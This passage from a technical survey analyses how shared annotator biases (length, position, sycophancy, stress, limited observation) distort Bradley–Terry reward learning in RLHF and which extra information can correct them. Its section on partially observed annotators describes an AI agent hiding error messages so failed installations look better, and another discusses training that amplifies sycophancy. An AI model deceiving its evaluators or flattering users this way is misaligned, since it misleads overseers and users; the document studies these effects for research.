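| Model | C's weight × 8 | C's weight × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One flip rate for all records | Impossible | Impossible |
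| A flip rate below one half for each pair | Impossible | 0 for A–B, 0.05 for A–C, 0.125 for B–C |
| Total-variation contamination | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.024 |
| Huber contamination | ε = 0.70 | ε = 0.0625 |
| Sparse corruption of records | Two thirds of records | Two thirds of records |
| Corrupted pairs | Both pairs that include C | Both pairs that include C |
| Byzantine annotators | All annotators | All annotators |

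In the flip models and the two ε models, the amount of contamination depends on how strongly the bias changes the outcomes. In the last three, it depends on how many records, pairs or annotators the bias affects, so weakening the bias doesn't reduce it.

**Flips.** A flip rate below one half can't reverse a preference, but the strong bias reverses both preferences that involve C. No flip rate can explain the result for B against C, because flipping every record would lower B's probability of winning only from 2/3 to 1/3, and the observed value is 1/5. Flips that depend on the winner can reproduce the data if 58% of A's wins over C and 70% of B's wins over C turn into losses. These rates are above one half and differ between pairs, and the data don't determine them.

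The bias lowers the probability of beating C by 0.467 for both A and B and leaves A against B unchanged. The total variation distance is the average over the three pairs, 0.31, so total-variation contamination can describe the bias if ε is at least 0.31. Under Huber contamination, every kind of record keeps at least 1 − ε of its clean frequency. B's wins over C fall to 30% of theirs, so ε must be at least 0.7.

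Budgets this large make the guarantees useless. Three equally strong items also fit within both budgets with room to spare, so any of the six possible orders could be the true one. It makes no difference whether the adversary in the model sees the data first, because a shared bias doesn't depend on how the sample turns out.

The budgets behave differently when the bias favours one item among many. With 100 items and every pair equally common, an eightfold bias towards one item affects 2% of the records. The total variation distance is then below 0.01, although that item's weight is eight times too high. A small ε for the whole dataset therefore doesn't rule out a large error in a particular item's weight. If the analyst fixed the pairs in advance, Huber contamination may still need ε close to 0.7 or more, however rare comparisons with the favoured item are, because it can't remove honest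 wins over that item.

**Sparse corruption of records.** Bukharin and colleagues say their shifts model an annotator's bias, but they assume that only a fraction of the data is biased. In the example, all 300 records that include C have a shift of 2.08 in C's favour. If the three answers had different lengths, all 450 records would have a shift.

Their error bound includes the term 4s/n, where s of the n records have shifts. With two thirds of the records shifted, this term stays at 2.67 however much data the analyst collects. The full bound multiplies it by at least 64, which gives more than 170. The ordinary fit's average squared error in score differences is only 2.9, so the theorem holds but would also allow far worse estimates.

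In the corrupted-pairs model, exact recovery requires clean pairs to outnumber corrupted pairs across every cut, but every pair across the cut between C and the other items is corrupted. The eightfold bias in the example raises C's share of the total weight from 1/7 to 4/7. It has the same form as the untraceable corruption that Agarwal and colleagues construct, in which an adversary rescales the weights on one side of a cut. Annotators with the same taste produce this corruption without the coordination that the adversary needs.

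An analyst who wrongly assumed that most pairs were clean would find that 4 : 2 : 8 matches every pair, and would accept the false weights.

The same thing happens when the bias favours a whole group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of evaluators who favour men over women when they compare job candidates. This bias distorts every comparison between a man and a woman but doesn't affect comparisons within each group. With 50 men and 50 women, it distorts 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs. The rankings within each group can be right while the relative position of the two groups is wrong.

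In the Byzantine annotator model, a bias that all annotators share makes every annotator corrupt, because none of them answers from the true weights. No guarantee covers the case where more than half of the annotators are corrupt. Methods that filter annotators find no one to remove, because no annotator disagrees with the others more than chance would predict.

An annotator without the bias would look unreliable. Suppose this person compares C with ten items as strong as A and ten as strong as B. They would choose C's opponent about 15 times, while a typical biased annotator would do so about 5 times, with a standard deviation of 2. A filter based on the median would flag the unbiased annotator. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes CrowdBT as adding each evaluator's probability of agreeing with the true preference to the Bradley–Terry model. CrowdBT would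 probably give this person a low reliability for the same reason.

Attention checks don't solve the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies in people's preferences that persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. The paper considers the objection that richer noise models, including ones with item-level effects, could absorb such systematic errors. If the bias is additive, these models need extra information to separate an item-level effect from the item's score, because the outcomes depend only on the sum of the two.

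### What a guarantee means for a weak bias

Total-variation contamination at ε = 0.024 and Huber contamination at ε = 0.0625 can both describe a shared bias that multiplies C's weight by only 1.2. These rates are modest, so the models' guarantees cover it, but they don't ensure that a method will find or remove it.

Suppose the analyst has unlimited data, observes the weights 4 : 2 : 1.2, and correctly assumes Huber contamination with ε = 0.0625. If A's and B's true weights are 4 and 2, C's could be anything from 1 to 1.31. Under total-variation contamination with ε = 0.024, the range is 1 to 1.42. C's true weight, 1, is at the edge of both ranges, and nothing in the data favours it over 1.2. By the same two-point argument as before, if C's true weight could be either 1 or 1.2, every method has an error of at least half of log 1.2, or 0.09, in C's log-odds against A or B in at least one of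 the two cases.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* expresses this limit through a quantity called the modulus of continuity, ω(ε). It is the largest possible error between two sets of parameters whose clean distributions are within total variation distance ε/(1 − ε) of each other. Up to a constant factor, the best achievable error is at least

max{M(0), ω(ε)},

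where M(0) is the best achievable error without contamination. Chen and colleagues construct estimators that reach the optimal rate for problems such as density estimation and sparse regression. An optimal estimator in this sense has the smallest possible worst-case error, up to a constant, but that error still includes ω(ε).

More data reduces only M(0). With 150 comparisons per pair, the weak bias shifts the win rates against C by 3 to 4 percentage points, which is about one standard error. With 15,000 comparisons, the standard error is a tenth as large, but the shift stays the same.

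A weak bias can still affect decisions. A bias that multiplies the weaker item's odds of winning by 1.2 reverses the order of two items if the stronger one should win less than 54.5% of the time. Training a language model on the fitted rewards can also amplify the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect for an ideally trained model with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from its starting point. If the bias adds Δr to one response's lead in reward over another, it multiplies the model's odds of producing the first response rather than the second by exp(Δr/τ). A factor of 1.2 in the preference odds means Δr ≈ 0.18, so with τ = 0.1 the trained model's odds change by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Real training may fall well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows that a small ε doesn't imply a small effect on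 behaviour.

### A bias that favours the better item

The weak bias towards C happened to pull the probabilities for C's pairs towards one half, so a separate flip rate for each pair could reproduce it. A bias towards A pushes the probabilities for A's pairs away from one half. If annotators overrate A by a factor of 1.2, its probability of beating B rises from 0.667 to 0.706, and its probability of beating C from 0.80 to 0.83. Symmetric flips cannot produce these increases, because they can only bring a probability closer to one half or reverse the preference.

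Correcting for flips would make the error worse. The true odds that A beats B are 2, and the observed odds are 2.4. If an analyst assumes a flip rate of 0.1 and applies the usual correction, the estimated probability that A beats B becomes 0.757, which means odds of 3.1. This will often happen when better answers also tend to be longer and an analyst mistakes a length bias for random flips.

Total-variation contamination can include the bias towards A at ε = 0.022, about the same as for C. Huber contamination needs ε = 0.14, compared with 0.0625 for C, because the bias towards A removes a larger share of the rarer outcomes, such as C's wins over A. The Huber rate for a multiplicative bias of a given size therefore depends on which items it favours, although a factor of 1.2 towards one item never needs more than 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17.

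### When only some annotators have the bias

Real biases may be common without being universal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider annotators whose judgement changes under stress, for example after reading distressing material for hours. If a share f of the annotations comes from people in this state, and the state changes their probability of preferring a response by δ, the overall probability becomes

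p + fδ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more annotations of the same kind doesn't reduce this shift, even if every annotation is independent.

Correlation between annotators is a separate problem, which makes the estimate less precise but leaves the average shift at fδ. For example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present rater stress as a hypothesis to test. They note that nobody has directly measured the within-group correlation among annotators who compare model outputs, and their values for f and δ are also illustrative.

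A bias that only some annotators have can be detectable in the data. Suppose half of the annotations in the running example follow the true weights and half follow 4 : 2 : 8. A beats C in 57% of comparisons, B beats C in 43%, and A still beats B in 67%. The odds of A over C are 1.31, but the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C are 1.53, so the pooled data no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An analyst would need about 2,100 comparisons of each pair for this discrepancy to reach two standard errors, or about 13,000 if 90% of the annotations were biased. If all of them were biased, the data would fit the model exactly, and no number of comparisons would reveal the bias.

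What the analyst detects is disagreement between annotators, and it doesn't show which group is right.

### Biases attached to items, presentation and pairs

Whether a shared bias is detectable in the data depends mainly on what the bias is tied to. It can change the log-odds of item i over item j in three ways.

| What the bias is attached to | Change in log-odds | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
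| The item, such as its length or tone | b_i − b_j | None |
| The presentation, such as which item annotators see first | +c if i comes first, −c if j does | Outcomes change when the order changes |
| The particular pair | c_ij, which need not be a difference between two item biases | Inconsistent loops, if the graph has loops |

An item bias affects every comparison that includes the item, so the data contain no comparisons of that item without the bias. Biases involving length, tone and flattery are usually item biases, since these are properties of the response itself.

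A presentation bias can vary between comparisons of the same two items. Suppose A would beat B 66.7% of the time without bias, but annotators favour whichever answer they see first, multiplying its odds of winning by 1.5. A then wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 57% when it comes second. If the records include the order, 150 comparisons of this pair are enough for the difference to exceed two standard errors. As with the one-sided flips earlier, randomising the order nearly cancels the bias, and A wins 66.1% of the time overall. A flip rate below 2% would have the same effect, so a model with a small flip rate for each pair describes this shared bias well.

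Randomizing the order matters because a presentation bias can turn into an item bias. If C always comes first, the bias multiplies C's odds against every opponent by 1.5, just as a bias towards C would. If annotators always see the items in the order A, B, C, the odds become 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 6 for A over C. The loop is inconsistent because 3 × 3 is 9, not 6, but an analyst who didn't know the order might blame a corrupted pair.

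*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* links the inconsistencies it discusses to prompt framing and content type. Framing is a kind of presentation, so a researcher can show the same two responses under different framings and compare the results. Content type is usually fixed for a given prompt, so a bias that depends on it is harder to detect.

A pair bias appears only when annotators compare two particular items. For example, they might notice a wrong figure in A only when it is next to C, which gives the correct one. Suppose this divides A's odds over C by 8, from 4 to 0.5, while A still beats B and B still beats C by 2 to 1. C now beats A by 2 to 1 as well, so HodgeRank gives all three items the same score and assigns the whole flow to the cyclic part. The inconsistency is obvious, but three items aren't enough to show which pair caused it.

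Even a pair bias is partly hidden, because the fitted scores absorb its gradient part. If every pair among n items is compared equally often and only one pair is distorted, the gradient part accounts for 2/n of the distortion's squared size, which is two thirds with three items but only 2% with 100. A large, well-connected dataset therefore makes pair biases much easier to detect, but it doesn't help with item biases.

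Reward-model data with only two responses per prompt contain no loops of comparisons that could reveal a pair bias or an item bias. Any pair bias there is mathematically the same as an item bias, since adding c to one response's score has the same effect on outcomes as changing the pair's log-odds by c.

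## Which models do describe shared bias, and what extra information do they need?

A model can describe a shared bias by including a separate term for it. The analyst usually cannot distinguish that term from the true scores using the comparison outcomes alone, and so needs further information, such as the order in which annotators saw the items, a few trusted comparisons, or what the annotators could see.

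### The order in which items appear

Order effects are the easiest case, because the analyst can record and vary the order. The usual model adds a constant h to the log-odds that the first item wins. Item i then beats item j with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j + h) when i comes first and σ(θ_i − θ_j − h) when it comes second. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this extension to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and note that it also describes home advantage in sport.

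In the earlier example, being first multiplied an item's odds by 1.5, so h is about 0.4. With h = 0.4, A's log-odds over B are 1.09 when A comes first (a probability of 0.75) and 0.29 when it comes second (0.57). Half their difference is 0.4, which is h, and half their sum is 0.69, the true difference in score. With 75 comparisons in each order, this pair alone gives an estimate of h with a standard error of about 0.18. Using all 450 records reduces the standard error to about 0.11.

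An analyst can sometimes estimate h even if each pair always appears in the same order. In the earlier example, annotators always saw the items in the order A, B, C, and the observed odds were 3, 3 and 6. An analyst who knows the order can calculate that being first multiplies the odds by 3 × 3/6 = 1.5. But this uses the only consistency check that three items provide, so a corrupted pair could be mistaken for an order effect.

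Random ordering also reduces the effect of a wrong value of h. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses one position term for many kinds of judgement, although some are more sensitive to position than others. To a first approximation, an error of δ in the position term moves an item's score by about δ/√m, where m is the number of comparisons. An error of 0.4 would move a score by about 0.04 after 100 comparisons.

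Leaving out the position effect h can make a useful annotator look unreliable. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a simulation in which an annotator's estimated sensitivity to quality fell from 1 to 0.08 as h rose from 0 to 4, but stayed at 1 when the model included h. For equally good items, leaving out h multiplies the estimated sensitivity by 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first item minus the probability of choosing the second. This reduces the estimate by only 4% at h = 0.4. At h = 4, recording the order makes each answer about 14 times as informative about quality.

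A single h may be too simple, because some items may gain more than others from coming first. Butler and Whelan describe a model that gives each item two weights, one for each position. Suppose A has weight 4 when first and 2 when second, while B has weight 3 in both positions. The data can determine these weights up to a common scale, but not which weight reflects an item's true quality. A ranks higher if we compare the items' first-position weights, but B ranks higher if we compare their second-position weights or the geometric mean of each item's two weights.

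### Length and other named features

Suppose the bias is proportional to a measurable feature, so that b_i = βf_i. If the feature is length, f_i is the number of words and β is the effect of each word on the log-odds. This leaves one unknown number, β, but ordinary comparisons still cannot determine it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons made by language models. Changing the assumed β did not change how well the model fitted, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

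In the earlier length example, where C is 300 words longer than A and B, the true weights 4 : 2 : 1 appear as 4 : 2 : 8. The correction depends on what the analyst assumes or knows.

| Assumption or extra information | Effect of 100 extra words on the odds | Corrected weights A : B : C |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators are unbiased | × 1 | 4 : 2 : 8 |
| Quality is unrelated to length | × 1.41 | 4 : 2 : 2.8 |
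| Trusted comparisons of A and C | × 2 | 4 : 2 : 1 |

The second row comes from fitting a straight line to the apparent scores against length and treating the slope as bias. Since C is the only long item, this correction always gives it the average score of A and B. Even if the annotators were unbiased and C were the best, the correction would move it from first place to second.

Trusted comparisons avoid this problem. If trusted annotators prefer A to C by 4 to 1 and ordinary annotators prefer C by 2 to 1, the bias multiplies C's odds by 8, or by 2 for each extra 100 words. With 100 trusted comparisons of A and C, and plenty of ordinary ones, the estimate of β per 100 words is 0.69 with a standard error of about 0.08. The same β corrects every other item if the bias is proportional to length. Trusted comparisons of A and B would not help, because those items are equally long.

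Xu and colleagues also studied a Bayesian version of the second row, which assumes that scores and biases are probably close to zero. It treats the part of the apparent scores that varies with the feature as bias, then shrinks that estimate somewhat. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the feature rose, and it became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. On a dataset where human raters also gave longer summaries higher scores, the method found 43% of the best summaries with the correction, down from 52% without it.

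Trusted comparisons can also help decide whether to apply such a correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if the corrected scores agreed with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ones. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But when the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with forty.

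A third approach is to write the same content in two ways, one short and one long, and have annotators compare them. The true scores cancel, which leaves only the bias and any order effect. If a version of an answer with 300 extra words beats the original by 8 to 1, the bias doubles the odds of winning for every 100 extra words. Xu and colleagues found that this design made it possible to estimate the bias from the comparisons without a prior. It still assumes that the extra words add no real value, which is safe only when the researcher writes them to add none. GPT-4o-mini always preferred answers with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration, yet it penalized obvious padding, so a correction based on word count alone would wrongly treat both the same way.

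*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties, and a tie between a long answer and a short one provides similar information. The tie has to reflect equal quality, because a tie from biased annotators would mean only that the answers seemed equally good to them. *BA-DPO* (2026) requires the analyst to specify which attribute carries the bias, then corrects for it in the DPO loss.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the factors behind genuine preferences can be identifiable even if nobody has measured the spurious ones. They make assumptions about how hidden factors generate the text, and these provide the extra information that trusted comparisons provide in the table. Their result doesn't contradict that of Xu and colleagues, who instead allow each item any score.

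### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to model with a fixed feature, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Each response either agrees with the user or corrects the mistake.

Their measure of bias is the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response drawn at random from the starting model. If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with unlimited data this average equals the mean learned reward for agreeing minus the mean for correcting. The reward model therefore gives agreeing responses a higher reward on average exactly when the measure is positive.

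Agreeing responses can be favored in most pairs and still have a lower mean reward than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. The average log-odds of agreement beating correction are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the mean reward is slightly higher for correcting the user.

The sign of this average determines how behaviour changes if training moves the model only slightly. With stronger training, the highest-scoring responses matter more. For an ideally trained model with penalty strength τ, agreement increases if the average of exp(reward/τ) is higher among agreeing responses than among corrections. At τ = 1 in the example, these averages are 1.35 and 1, so training makes the model more sycophantic despite the negative gap. Agreement would fall only if τ were above about 11, where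 training hardly changes the model.

If the preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry exactly, Shapira and colleagues need a larger bias to guarantee a reward gap. The average log-odds must then exceed e/(d(1 − d)), where e is the average error in the fitted probabilities for the mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between d and 1 − d. With e = 0.02 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.22, or odds of about 1.25 to 1.

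Their correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

τ log(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if this is negative, where m is the average of exp(reward/τ) in each group. In the example with τ = 1, it is 0.30. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting model is the closest to the ordinary trained model, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all models that agree with the user's mistake no more often than the starting model did. A separate penalty for each prompt would be expensive to compute, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

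This correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and someone must know that the user's belief is false. On questions of taste or politics, a preference for responses that agree with the user might reflect their actual quality. The correction also leaves the starting model's faults in place. If that model agreed with a false belief half the time, the corrected model may too.

Changing how the data are collected might reduce the bias itself. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Randomly assigning the same responses to either the prompt's author or an independent annotator would test this conjecture.

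### Annotators who see only part of what happened

A shared bias can also arise because annotators lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while the annotator sees only a log. If the agent hides its error messages, a failed installation may look better than an honest attempt. Every annotator who sees the log could make the same mistake.

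In their model, each state has a reward, and a trajectory's return is its total reward, with later rewards possibly discounted. An annotator who sees a log assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced it, then judges the log by the average of their returns, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities form a belief matrix M, with a row for every log and a column for every trajectory. If G is the vector of true returns, then MG contains the annotator's estimated return for each log, and choices between logs follow the Bradley–Terry model with these estimates as scores.

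If the analyst knows M, unlimited comparisons determine G up to a constant and any change G′ that averages to zero for every log (MG′ = 0) and can be produced by some assignment of rewards to states. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

In one of their examples, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose annotators think the two cases are equally likely. Returns of 6 for the normal installation and 2 for the one with hidden errors average 4, but so do returns of 1 and 7. Both pairs give the same comparisons, so we cannot tell which is correct even if we know exactly what annotators believe. An agent trained on the second pair would learn to hide errors.

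In another example, an empty log could mean that the agent installed a package silently or that it skipped the task. Apart from adding a constant, only one pattern of change in the returns would leave the comparisons the same given the evaluator's beliefs, and no assignment of rewards to individual states can produce it. The ambiguity is therefore zero, and the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant.

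Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four small cases with simulated annotators. A method that used the correct beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

Nobody knows real annotators' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in M causes at most a proportional error in the returns, but the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose annotators are 51% confident of success after seeing one log and 49% after seeing another. The difference between the logs' average returns is 2% of the true difference between success and failure. An analyst who assumed 52% and 48% would infer half the true difference. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) includes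 a bias term of order √ε for an average belief error of ε, and collecting more comparisons does not remove it.

Annotators may also have wrong beliefs about what the agent can do, and might prefer a risky plan because they overestimate the agent's ability to carry it out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds the loss that results from a disagreement of size δ about one action in one state. With noiseless preferences and some further assumptions, the loss is at most δ/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor for future rewards, so the bound is 100δ when g = 0.99.

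### Reliability that varies by comparison

Annotators may fall for a bias on some comparisons and avoid it on others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability D that a recorded choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. They multiply the difference in reward by

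w = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply the weight changes around it. A choice that looks biased gets a weight close to 0, and one that looks sound gets a weight close to 1.

This can reverse a biased majority because D depends on which response the annotator chose. If an annotator picks the sound answer to a misleading question, that record keeps a high weight. If a pair has three biased choices for every sound one, the sound answer gets the higher score only if its records have more than three times the weight of the others. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, detector scores of 0.4 for the sound choice and 0.6 for the biased one give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, a ratio of about 2.7, which is slightly too low. Scores of 0.3 and 0.7 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of about 7, which is high enough.

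The weight must depend on the choice to change which answer has the majority, because a weight that depended only on the question would be the same for both choices. But the probabilities of the two outcomes then need not add up to one, which is also a flaw of R³M's shifts. It is therefore better to treat the method as a way of reweighting records than as a description of how annotators choose.

Horter and colleagues tested it on a dataset of questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the varying weights gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed weight.

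The extra information here is the detector's judgement. On held-out pairs, the detector identified the more biased answer 82% of the time, whereas only 25% of the simulated labels were correct, so it probably supplied most of the useful signal. Horter and colleagues also needed some trusted data. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types on which the detector was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those types. They also used known correct answers to help choose k and t.

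The method worked only for biases that the detector could identify. On all 21 biases where the detector was right over 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with training with a fixed weight. On the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. A detector trained on human preferences might have the same bias toward long or flattering answers as the annotators, and it would then give the biased choices high weights.

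*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that differences in how much attention annotators pay can also make a Bradley–Terry fit converge to the wrong reward, even with unlimited data. Weighting each comparison would help only if the analyst could tell what the annotators had overlooked.

### Annotators whose state changes

The previous section gave Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculations of how a shared shift survives averaging. In their model, the score of a response depends on the annotator's state s. The probability of preferring a response with score r(s) to one with score r′(s) is σ(r(s) − r′(s)), and the dataset contains the average of this probability over all the states that occurred. They hypothesize that stress makes annotators prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

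Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators might carry stress over from other work, such as labelling violent content, or that the comparisons themselves might include distressing material. Distinguishing these causes requires a record of each annotator's earlier tasks. Preference datasets rarely include one, so the researchers propose indirect measures, such as time on task and the share of sensitive prompts an annotator has recently seen.

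If the analyst knew which comparisons came from stressed annotators, the shift would be easy to measure. An illustrative shift of 15 percentage points would equal two standard errors with about 90 independent comparisons of evenly matched responses from annotators in each state, stressed and unstressed. But the responses must be comparable across the two states. Distressing prompts may call for warmer responses, so a change in preferences could reflect the prompts instead of the annotators. Randomly assigning annotators to distressing or neutral work before they judge the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

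Even then, the experiment would measure only the effect of stress relative to the neutral condition. A bias that annotators had in both conditions would cancel out.

The paper contains no such data. Only the first of its five predictions is directly about annotators. It predicts that their preference for unconditional support will grow with their exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires private company records. The other four are about differences between trained models, such as whether some offer more emotional support on distressing prompts but not on neutral ones. Such differences would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a company might have designed its model to respond that way.

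### Putting a limit on the bias

An analyst who cannot estimate the bias may still be able to limit its size. Suppose no item's bias exceeds Γ in either direction, so that |b_i| ≤ Γ. With unlimited data, the fitted difference between two items is

(θ_i − θ_j) + (b_i − b_j).

The second part lies between −2Γ and 2Γ. The fitted order is therefore certain to be right only if the fitted difference exceeds 2Γ.

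For fitted weights of 4:2:1, the differences in log weight are 0.69 for A over B and for B over C, and 1.39 for A over C. At Γ = 0.3, all three exceed 2Γ = 0.6, so the analyst can accept the whole order. At Γ = 0.4, the analyst can accept only A over C. With limited data, the lower end of the confidence interval has to exceed 2Γ. With 150 comparisons of each pair, the 95% interval for A over B starts at about 0.41, so the analyst can accept A over B only for Γ up to about 0.2.

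The guarantee depends entirely on Γ. In the length example, where the fitted weights were 4 : 2 : 8, an analyst who chose Γ = 0.3 would wrongly accept that C is better than A. Γ must be at least 1.04 to cover the actual bias. Adding the same amount to every item's bias changes nothing, so the biases can be set to −1.04 for A and B and +1.04 for C. With Γ = 1.04, the analyst would accept an order only if the fitted odds exceeded 8 to 1, and so would accept none, not even the correct order between A and B.

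The rule leaves fewer orders open when it uses what is known about the bias. If the bias depends only on length and each extra 100 words adds at most 0.8 to the log-odds, the limit for a pair is 0.8 times the difference in length, in hundreds of words. A and B are equally long, so their limit is 0 and their order is safe. For C and A the limit is 2.4, which is above the fitted difference of 0.69, so their order stays open.

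Statisticians use similar limits when they study cause and effect without an experiment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such an analysis gives a set of possible answers instead of a single number. *Extended Sensitivity Analysis for Heterogeneous Unmeasured Confounding* (Fogarty and Hasegawa, 2017) points out that in paired studies, a limit on the largest bias can be too pessimistic if only a few pairs are severely biased. Its method limits the typical bias as well as the maximum. A similar extension might suit preference data in which most responses have similar lengths but a few are very long.

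Sometimes the analyst has to choose an item even though the order is uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards consistent with the data. When the limit on the bias, Γ, is the same for every item, that is still the item with the highest fitted score. If this item leads the runner-up by g, the analyst can lose at most 2Γ − g by choosing it, or nothing if g is larger than 2Γ.

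### When the model of the annotator is slightly wrong

All these corrections rely on a model of how people choose, and no such model is exact. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They study demonstrations, in which a person acts and the analyst infers what the person wanted, so their theorems do not directly cover pairwise comparisons.

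Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they can take any dataset and any assumed model and construct a true model that is almost identical to the assumed one, yet makes the squared error in the inferred reward parameters more than half its largest possible value. The two models differ only at the exact actions in the dataset. Those actions have almost no total probability, so the models remain close, but maximum likelihood depends on the probability density at those points. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

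Their second result rules it out by assuming that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model.

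Many simulated biases satisfied the assumption, although Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

A single Bradley–Terry pair behaves similarly. For a small bias, the squared error in the score difference is about 2/(p(1 − p)) times the divergence, where p is the probability that the first item wins. If annotators overrate C by a factor of 1.2, the divergence for B against C is only 0.0038, but the error in the score difference is 0.18. Halving that error would require cutting the divergence to a quarter. For a pair with p = 0.99, the same divergence would allow an error of nearly 0.9, so a model that predicts choices almost perfectly can still be badly wrong about the score difference in a lopsided pair.

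Later results on learning from demonstrations are less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even small mistakes about how the environment works or how much the person discounts the future can have this effect. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an earlier result in which the model of noisy choice behind Bradley–Terry was robust to a range of specific errors, while a model of perfectly optimal behaviour was robust to none.

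## What does evidence from real and simulated preference data show?

Contamination models differ in where they predict errors. Random flips should affect long and short responses alike, while a shared bias should favour responses with a particular feature. Researchers have found clear biases of the second kind in reward models. This is weaker evidence about annotators, because a reward model can acquire a bias that its annotators do not have.

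### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer as a plain one, so that both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

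Reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Some of this is sampling noise. If each person prefers the better answer with probability 2/3, as with A against B in the running example, a majority of three picks the worse answer 26% of the time, so even a model that always chose the better answer would disagree with the majority that often. Noise alone would keep the expected rate below one half, but for jargon and vagueness the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

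Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices. Flips at a rate below one half can weaken a correlation but cannot reverse its sign. The reward models seem to have learned to favour features that people mildly disliked.

To look for the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time (odds of 1.9). When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time (odds of 1.2). Even the smaller imbalance could have a large effect, because a reward model always picks the response with the higher score. If two responses are otherwise equal and the model adds log 1.2, or 0.18, for jargon, it will pick the one with jargon every time. The models' 89.5% preference for lists therefore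 shows that the bias is consistent, but not that it is large.

The imbalance does not prove that the annotators were biased. Expert answers may contain more jargon, and annotators may have chosen them for their expertise. A reward model trained on those correct labels could learn to reward jargon itself, as the robot arm's reward model in an earlier section learned features that merely accompanied success. The jargon figure could also be partly due to chance. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, 54.4% would be only about two standard errors from one half.

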